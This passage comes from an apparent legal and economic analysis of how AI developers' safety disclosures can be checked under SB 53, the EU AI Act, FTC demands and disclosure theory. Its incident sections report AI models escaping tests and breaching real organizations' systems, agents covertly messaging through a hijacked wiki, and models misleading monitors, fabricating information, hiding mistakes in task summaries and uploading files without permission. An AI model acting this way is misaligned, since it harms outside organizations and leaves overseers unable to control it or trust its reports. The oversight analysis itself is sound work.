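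Two employees believe OpenAI dismissed them over their contacts with outside evaluators. Even if they are right, SB 53's whistleblower protections might not help them, because the law does not protect disclosures to evaluators.

### Anonymous testimony about unreleased models

Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, cites more than two dozen sources familiar with internal debates at OpenAI and Anthropic. They said many employees no longer believed the companies' strongest unreleased models could be released safely, and that these models had been difficult or impossible to control in some internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Employees also feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety.

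The number of sources makes it unlikely that somebody invented the story. It is weaker evidence for the details, because two dozen people may all have heard about the same test at the same meeting. Mills does not say which company's models gave human monitors misleading explanations, when this happened or in what test. Without those facts, nobody can compare the testimony with a particular sentence in a system card or prospectus.

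It is better evidence of internal disagreement, which can matter under *Omnicare*. But anonymous sources can't easily show how senior the dissenters were or whether they had worked on the safeguards in question.

OpenAI's spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back "even when it costs us". The spokesperson also said Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security. In the replies Mills quotes, neither spokesperson confirms or denies that models had deceived monitors.

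Lawyers often use a fall in the share price as evidence that news was material. IBTimes UK notes that Anthropic's shares fell below their offering price on the day the article appeared, but the wider sell-off in technology shares makes that weak evidence.

### Two incidents and their dates

Developers' systems record incidents that staff may not notice for months. Brinsa's *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence* (2026) gives the dates of Anthropic's breaches during misconfigured evaluations. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that OpenAI's agents used an abandoned website to message each other.

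| | Anthropic's breaches | OpenAI's agents on the wiki |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | Models got into the real systems of three organizations | Agents wrote about 18,000 posts over two months |
| When it happened | From April 2026 | Spring 2026 |
| Who found it | Anthropic, in late July, in old transcripts | Outside researchers |
| When the company spoke publicly | 30 July | 5 September |
| What it knew before then | Apparently nothing until late July | Its leaders had known for weeks, according to Reuters |

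Anthropic searched its transcripts only after OpenAI announced on 21 July that its own models had broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic checked more than 140,000 evaluation runs, according to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*. At one organization, a model had taken credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Another model had published a malicious software package that stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. The two organizations Anthropic managed to contact had noticed nothing.

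An outside auditor would probably have missed all three incidents. If each took up one run, an auditor who checked 300 of the 140,000 runs at random would have had a 0.6% chance of finding at least one. A 95% chance would have required checking about 88,000.

California's law probably did not require Anthropic to report the breaches. The law covers critical safety incidents, which involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, or a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Anthropic knew of no injuries and said it had found no evidence that the models tried to evade oversight. Even if a breach had qualified, the 15-day deadline would have started when Anthropic discovered it in July, three months after the first breach.

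The EU's rules are less clear. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the Code of Practice that both companies signed sets a five-day deadline for cybersecurity breaches. But the Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that this exemption probably covers the Hugging Face attack. A European Commission official disagreed, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, saying that the Act doesn't apply during testing but does once a model escapes the test and affects the EU market. The exemption would be harder to invoke for a model already on sale at the time of the incident.

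The clearest false statement in Anthropic's case was the line in the prompt that the models had no internet access. No disclosure law covers what a developer tells its own model. But if Anthropic told customers or officials between April and July that all its tests ran in isolation, that statement was also false. The FTC would not have to prove that the company knew it was false. Under SB 53, if the statement concerned catastrophic risk, the good-faith exception would depend on whether a reasonable developer would have checked the network or read the transcripts sooner.

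The developer's knowledge matters more in the wiki case. OpenAI published the system card for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, two days before it confirmed what had happened on the wiki. If its leaders had known for weeks, the company could not claim that it was unaware of the incident when it described in the card how it monitored its agents. That alone would not make the card misleading, because OpenAI also disclosed there that Astra could sometimes get past internal monitors. An investigator would need to know which model had used the wiki and whether the incident contradicted a specific claim in the card.

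OpenAI has since filed a report on the wiki with the Commission. The Commission won't say when it received the report, so outsiders can't judge whether OpenAI reported without undue delay. It is also unclear which deadline applied, because the code's deadlines are for particular kinds of harm and nobody has shown that the agents stole anything or caused measurable damage. Under California law, the agents' messages could count as a critical safety incident only if the agents had used them to deceive OpenAI and had materially increased catastrophic risk.

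The federal government announced a broader rule only in October. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that the White House's new Super Intelligence Force responded to Anthropic's use of government systems by telling AI companies to report and fix incidents immediately. The legal basis for this instruction is unclear, but knowingly sending the government a false incident report could be a crime under 18 U.S.C. 1001.

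### When the model keeps the records

Internal records, which investigators usually treat as more reliable than public statements, are less safe to rely on when an AI model writes them. On 16 September, OpenAI described six cases of misbehaviour by its models, including some in which they fabricated information or left instructions in task summaries to conceal mistakes, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals more AI misadventures, as models evade oversight*.

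Task summaries matter because a model on a long job may rely on them once it can no longer hold the earlier steps in memory. Suppose a model runs 100 tests, spoils ten of them and writes itself a summary with an instruction not to mention the problem. It later reports a score based on the other 90. An employee who copies that score into a system card would unknowingly publish a misleading figure. The full transcript might reveal the mistake, but someone would have to read it, and transcripts can also contain faked output, as METR found at OpenAI.

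In another of the six cases, models uploaded files to the internet without permission so they could cite them. A person checking such a citation would find a real file and might not realize that the model had put it there. The upload date would be a better clue to its origin than the file itself.

OpenAI also said it would aim to disclose, among other things, behaviour that "challenges a claim in a published safety assessment". This amounts to a promise to tell readers when new evidence undermines a system card. But OpenAI promised only to disclose "examples that provide useful evidence", so it can choose which examples to publish.

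Incident counts vary widely with the definition. OpenAI described six cases in that report, while California cites more than 80 losses of control during testing. Mother Jones, citing Axios, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models bypassed monitors or guardrails, most of them unpublished. These figures can all be correct because, as Brinsa points out, the largest includes failed attempts and tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. A developer that published the smallest figure as its total would mislead readers by omission.

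### The Commission's information requests

The European Commission first used its power to demand information from AI developers in late August, less than a month after it could begin enforcing the rules. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the Commission had sent questions about security to about ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese developers, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. The Commission asked how the companies protect their models, use outside evaluators and monitor models already on the market.

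The Commission sent a second set of questions to developers that had not published adequate summaries of their training data. Virkkunen put the number of companies at about 20, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* puts it at more than 30. These requests could eventually test claims about training data that outsiders can now check only by looking for signs of memorization.

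OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily given the Commission documents about their incidents. Officials judged the documents insufficient and demanded more, according to a Euronews report cited in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). On 6 November, the Commission sent both companies further questions, asking how many incidents had occurred and which had happened in Europe. Virkkunen said the companies had filed incident reports but officials still lacked an overall picture, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The Commission had learned of some incidents from the press.

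She also said the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. This limits what any demand for records can achieve. If the Commission had asked Anthropic in June for a list of all its security breaches, the company could have answered honestly and left out the three it had not yet found. It could still have faced a fine for an incomplete answer if officials thought it had been negligent in not searching its transcripts.

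In early December, the Commission was planning to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. A Commission spokesperson said it had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. The Commission has not found that either company broke the AI Act. If it opens proceedings, the companies will probably challenge its view that the Act covers models that escape from tests. The sources suggested that the Commission could avoid that objection by treating the incidents as a failure to assess risks properly during internal research.

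### The FTC's investigation

The FTC confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. Officials say it began the investigation in the summer, before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. On 14 October the agency sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, which are similar to subpoenas. An FTC spokesperson confirmed the demands to CBS News, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*.

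The contents of the demands are less certain because the details come from one unnamed source in Curi's report. Each demand is more than 50 pages long and covers documents about security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies. The FTC also plans to make senior executives testify and to send demands to outside AI organizations. According to Brinsa, the agency intends to request information from METR.

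In a deception case, the FTC has to compare what a company told customers with what was true, so it makes sense to ask for both marketing materials and incident records. Brinsa gives the example of a seller telling a business in a sales presentation that agents run in contained environments. If the seller's logs showed that its agents had repeatedly escaped, the FTC could treat the presentation as a false claim about the product. The same logs would be less useful in a case about a research paper that no customer read.

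Privacy claims may be easier to prove false. On 25 September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had sent data from internal systems to outside websites, including 53 images that ChatGPT users had uploaded. The users had not opted out of letting OpenAI train on their data, but permission to train on an image does not include permission to post it on a public website. Many people would consider that difference important when choosing a chatbot.

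The FTC has not said whether it is building a deception case, and the demands are not a finding that anyone misled consumers. Companies can ask the agency to withdraw or narrow a demand. If they refuse to comply, the FTC has to ask a court to enforce it. The agency generally keeps the documents it receives confidential, so the public may not see them unless the FTC brings a case.

### Congress and the courts

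A developer's reply to a letter from a member of Congress can reveal how it interprets an earlier promise, even though the letter has no legal force. In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people, and said it would dedicate 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to that work. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing unnamed sources, that the team never received anything close to that amount. Two months later, Senator Brian Schatz and four colleagues asked OpenAI whether it would honour the commitment.

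OpenAI answered that the 20% had always been meant for safety work across the whole company. That makes the promise much easier to keep, because safety work could include stopping an existing chatbot from giving harmful answers. The exchange did not show how much computing power OpenAI had used for safety work. To find out, the senators would have needed the company's records of which teams used its chips.

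A congressional committee can subpoena such records, and a company that knowingly lies in a committee investigation risks prosecution under 18 U.S.C. 1001. After Mills's article appeared, Representative Greg Casar said the public deserved to hear directly from the employees raising the alarm, and Schatz called it "absolutely indefensible" to delay action until the next year. Both were calling for oversight, but their statements had no power to compel evidence.

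Lawsuits can produce records that no regulator has asked for, because each side can require the other to hand over relevant documents and answer questions under oath. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October, alleging it had misled users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot. If the case proceeds, they could ask for internal tests of how the chatbot treats children. Records about hacking or training compute would be harder to get because they have little to do with the claims.

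A copyright lawsuit that authors brought against Anthropic shows how much litigation can reveal. In a June 2025 order, the judge wrote that the company had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books and that one of its founders knew the copies he downloaded were pirated. The Claude 4 system card, published a month earlier, described the model's training data in general terms. The downloads alone don't prove that description false, because they don't show which models were trained on the pirated copies. The judge ruled that training on books was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated ones was not, and Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion before a trial could bring out more of its records.

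## Whether penalties produce accurate reports or silence

A developer with a bad test result can publish it, lie about it or say nothing. Penalties for false statements discourage lying, but they may lead the developer to say nothing rather than publish the result. Economists have studied this choice since the early 1980s, and their models show when staying silent benefits a company.

### When readers treat silence as bad news

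Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gives the example of a monopolist selling boxes of apples. The seller can't lie, and buyers know that the seller has counted the apples. If the label reads "at least six apples", buyers conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have claimed seven. If there is no label, they assume the box is empty. The seller therefore does best by stating the true number.

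The same thing can happen with test results. Suppose 300 developers each run the same safety test, and 100 get a good result, 100 a middling one and 100 a poor one. Customers would pay $100 a month for a model they knew to be good, $60 for a middling one and $20 for a poor one. Customers know that every developer has run the test, and nobody can lie about the result.

1. If every developer stays silent, customers pay the average, $60. Developers with good results can get $100 by publishing, so they publish.
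2. The silent models are now worth $40 on average. Developers with middling results can get $60 by publishing, so they publish too.
3. Only the poor models are left. Customers pay $20 for any silent model, so hiding a poor result gains nothing.

Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) reaches the same conclusion for a salesman who has several pieces of data and can hide but not falsify them. The result holds only if buyers can check the statement "I have reported everything I know."

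Milgrom also considered buyers who can take in only a few pieces of data. The salesman then reports the best ones, and buyers assume that the rest are no better than the worst of those he reported. Readers of a benchmark announcement could reason the same way, but only if they knew how many tests had been run. For example, readers who knew that Meta had tried 27 variants of Llama 4 could have taken about 22 points off its Arena score, by the earlier calculation.

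### When silence pays

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information that would change their company's share price but not its future earnings. One answer is that investors often can't tell whether a manager has the information.

Suppose another 300 developers never ran the test. Their models are equally likely to be good, middling or poor, so they are worth $60 on average. Customers can't distinguish these developers from ones hiding a result. Developers with good and middling results still publish, so the silent developers have 300 untested models and 100 poor ones, worth (300 × $60 + 100 × $20) / 400, or $50 on average. A developer with a poor result gets $50 by staying silent and only $20 by publishing.

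| Developers that never ran the test | Price of a silent model | Gain from hiding a poor result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $20 | $0 |
| 100 | $40 | $20 |
| 300 | $50 | $30 |
| 900 | $56 | $36 |

Developers that never ran the test lose money because of this. If there are 300 of them, each gets $50 for a model worth $60 on average, even though it has no result to hide.

Unreported evaluations resemble this second case. Readers of a system card don't know which tests a developer ran or how often it ran them, so they can't treat a missing result as a bad one. They often can't verify the published results either, but developers would benefit from staying silent even if readers could. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes a close variant in which a test is sometimes inconclusive, so a seller with a bad result can stay silent and pass for one with an inconclusive result. Evaluations of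 dangerous capabilities are often inconclusive, which makes it easy for developers to hide bad results this way.

Anything that reveals a test took place makes silence less profitable. Dye found in *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures* that companies withhold less as investors become more likely to learn whether a company has information. Suppose whistleblowers and auditors expose half the developers hiding poor results. Customers pay $20 for the exposed developers' models and about $54 for models from the other silent developers. A developer with a poor result can then expect about $37 from silence, so hiding the result gains it $17 instead of $30.

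Some developers may reveal that they withheld test results. For example, if outsiders find a serious flaw in several models, the price of a model whose developer has published no result might drop to $10. A developer with an unpublished result that would raise its model's price to $20 would then gain by publishing it. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, suggest that reassuring news released after outside bad news can show that managers had been withholding information. An investigator who sees a developer publish a reassuring test result just after a scandal should therefore check when the developer ran the test.

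### Rules can discourage testing

If Grossman's assumptions hold, a law against lying is enough, because sellers disclose everything voluntarily. If readers don't know what results a developer has, a law requiring disclosure could make developers report poor results, but it could also discourage them from testing.

Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, found that sellers will leave a product untested only if disclosure is mandatory. In the example, suppose a perfectly enforced law makes every developer that runs the test publish its result. Customers then know that a silent developer didn't run the test, and they pay $60 for its model. A developer that runs the test can expect the average of $100, $60 and $20, which is also $60, but it has to pay for the test, so it is better off not testing.

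A disclosure law needs to specify which tests developers must run. SB 53 mostly lets each large developer decide this in its own framework. DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2018), in *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, predict that sellers who choose their own tests will tend to choose simple pass/fail ones. A developer whose framework sets a threshold of 25% could report only that its model was "below the threshold", which would be true whether the model scored 2% or 24%.

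### What a false statement costs

A penalty deters a false statement if

p × F > G

Here p is the chance that the developer has to pay, F is the penalty and G is what the developer gains by misreporting. The chance of paying is lower than the chance of detection, because someone must also bring a case and win it.

California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, while the EU's is 3% of worldwide turnover in the previous financial year. Anthropic's full-year revenue in 2025 was $4.585 billion, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*. Three percent of that is about $138 million. The maximum for a fine in 2027 would be at least $1 billion, because it would be based on 2026 revenue, which had already reached about $33.2 billion by the end of September.

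To compare these with a possible gain, suppose Anthropic could avoid delaying a model by a week by misreporting a score. Its third-quarter revenue averaged about $1.3 billion a week. If the delay would have cost it 1% of a week's revenue, it would gain about $13 million by misreporting.

| Maximum penalty | Expected cost if the chance of paying is 20% | Chance of paying needed to deter a $13 million gain |
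|---|---|---|
| California, $1 million | $200,000 | Even certainty would not be enough |
| EU, $138 million (2025 revenue) | $28 million | 9% |
| EU, $1 billion (revenue from January to September 2026) | $200 million | 1.3% |

Actual fines could be far lower than these maximums, but California could multiply its penalty by counting several violations. It is also very uncertain how likely developers are to pay a fine, and California doesn't require audits, which could make fines more likely. Center for AI Safety's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* predicts that the state will rely on whistleblowers to learn whether developers comply.

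Investor suits are a separate cost. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) notes that SB 53 gives private parties no right to sue over noncompliance, but shareholders can still sue under securities law. A 1% fall in the share price of a company worth $2 trillion costs its shareholders $20 billion. Settlements usually recover only a small part of such losses, but even 1% of $20 billion would be $200 million.

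Lost trust could cost a developer more than a fine. Two customers provided nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, and many large clients had no long-term contract, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*. If the two were equally large, losing one for a year would have cost about $570 million at 2025 revenue, four times the EU's maximum fine for that year. But a customer happy with a model's coding may not leave over a misreported biology score.

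All these consequences make lying less attractive, but they don't necessarily make honesty more attractive than silence. In the example with 300 untested developers, a developer with a poor result would get $100 by falsely claiming a good one, if customers believed it, $50 by saying nothing, and $20 by publishing the poor result. An expected penalty of more than $50 for lying would stop the lie, but the developer would then stay silent. Raising the fine for false statements wouldn't change that, however high it went, because silence would still bring in $30 more than publishing. To get the result published, the law must also make the developer expect to lose more than $30 for leaving it out.

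### Does SB 53 discourage talk about catastrophic risk?

Soon after the governor signed SB 53 in 2025, some commenters objected that it could encourage silence. The law penalizes large developers for false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk but doesn't require anyone to discuss the subject in interviews or blog posts, so a company's staff might be safest avoiding it. Others replied that large developers can't stay silent altogether, because the law requires them to publish their frameworks and summaries of their risk assessments. They added that companies already had reasons not to talk about catastrophe. The critics answered that these requirements don't remove the incentive to say less elsewhere.

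The good-faith exception should protect most frank warnings. A researcher who says on a podcast that she sees a 10% chance of catastrophe is giving an opinion, and she is safe if it is sincere and reasonable. A claim that a model cannot help anyone make a biological weapon is riskier, because an internal test may contradict it. If a lawyer deletes that claim because nobody can support it, the public loses nothing. The greater danger is that lawyers also delete accurate details, since precise statements are the easiest to prove wrong.

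Requiring certain content doesn't solve this problem if developers can meet the requirement with vague wording. A summary of a risk assessment might include "the March checkpoint solved 18 of 100 hacking tasks in one attempt each" or "our testing did not identify significant cyber risk". An investigator could disprove the first statement with a single log file, but the second depends on what the developer meant by "significant", and the good-faith exception gives the developer a further defence.

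Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* (2026) criticizes SB 53 for asking companies to describe what they do without having to prove that it works. Americans for Responsible Innovation goes further, arguing that a developer could lawfully announce that it does "essentially nothing" about the risks the law covers because it considers them unimportant, and could abandon a commitment by publishing an updated policy. The group preferred an earlier version of New York's RAISE Act that would have required reasonable safeguards, but New York has since repealed that version.

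Industry critics have also complained about vagueness, for a different reason. Semafor's *How California’s AI safety proposal could pose more risks* quotes an analyst writing for the trade group Chamber of Progress, who called the bill "a compliance minefield without clear standards". A form with fixed fields for the checkpoint, harness and number of attempts would help with both complaints, because developers would know what to report and would find it harder to avoid specifics by using general language.

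Companies that face liability can still say a lot about risk. Section 11 also penalizes omissions, and Anthropic's prospectus has nearly twice as many pages on risk factors as on the business, by Business Today's count. But much of this material consists of general warnings, with little information about particular test results.

### Evidence from other industries

Studies of corporate forecasts give conflicting evidence about whether lawsuits discourage disclosure. Two studies support the chilling-effect objection. Johnson, Kasznik and Nelson (2001) examined 523 technology and drug companies and found that more of them issued forecasts in the year after a 1995 US law protected forecasts from some investor suits. Rogers and Van Buskirk (2009) examined 827 shareholder suits over disclosure and found that the sued companies gave investors less information afterwards.

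Houston, Lin, Liu and Wei (2019) found the opposite. After a 1999 appeals court ruling made investor suits harder to win in the western United States, companies there issued fewer earnings forecasts than companies elsewhere. One explanation is that an early warning about poor earnings protects a company from being accused of hiding them. None of these findings transfers easily to catastrophic risk, because investors can check an earnings forecast against actual results within months, but no later report will show how likely a catastrophe was.

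Disclosure rules can also drive companies out of a market. *Regulating Product Communication* cites Bushee and Leuz (2005), who found that US reporting rules raised costs so much that smaller firms left the over-the-counter share market. This is less of a concern for frontier AI laws, which apply most of their duties only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

Many US drug trials missed their reporting deadlines while the regulator had large penalties but didn't use them. US law requires sponsors of many trials to post results on a public website within a year of completion, with fines of up to $10,000 for each day of delay, a limit that has since risen with inflation. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) checked 4,209 trials that were due to report. Only 41% had reported on time, and 64% had reported at all. The government had not fined anyone by then, so sponsors could reasonably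 put the chance of a fine close to zero. Companies complied more often than universities and hospitals. The study did not check whether the posted results were accurate.

Registering a trial in advance may do more for accuracy. Kaplan and Irvin (2015) compared large trials, funded by a US government institute, of drugs or dietary supplements for treating or preventing cardiovascular disease. Before 2000, 17 of 30 reported a significant benefit. After 2000, when researchers had to name their main outcome in advance, two of 25 did. Researchers had probably been choosing the most favourable outcome after seeing the data, but medicine also changed over those decades, and a before-and-after comparison can't separate the causes. AI developers would find registration easier to evade, because they can secretly run an evaluation overnight before registering it, which nobody can do with a trial of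 thousands of patients.

The strongest evidence on accuracy comes from a randomized experiment with 473 factories in Gujarat, India. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) sent other teams to repeat some of the measurements. The auditors had reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did.

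The researchers randomly chose a group of factories, assigned auditors to them at random, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund, rechecked some of their readings and later added a bonus for accuracy. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory had met the limit, and the factories also polluted less. Because the researchers introduced the changes together, the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Repeating a smoke measurement is also easier than deciding whether a model that cheated on a test passed it. Even so, the results are a reason for concern about Illinois, where developers will choose their own auditors and can pay them directly.
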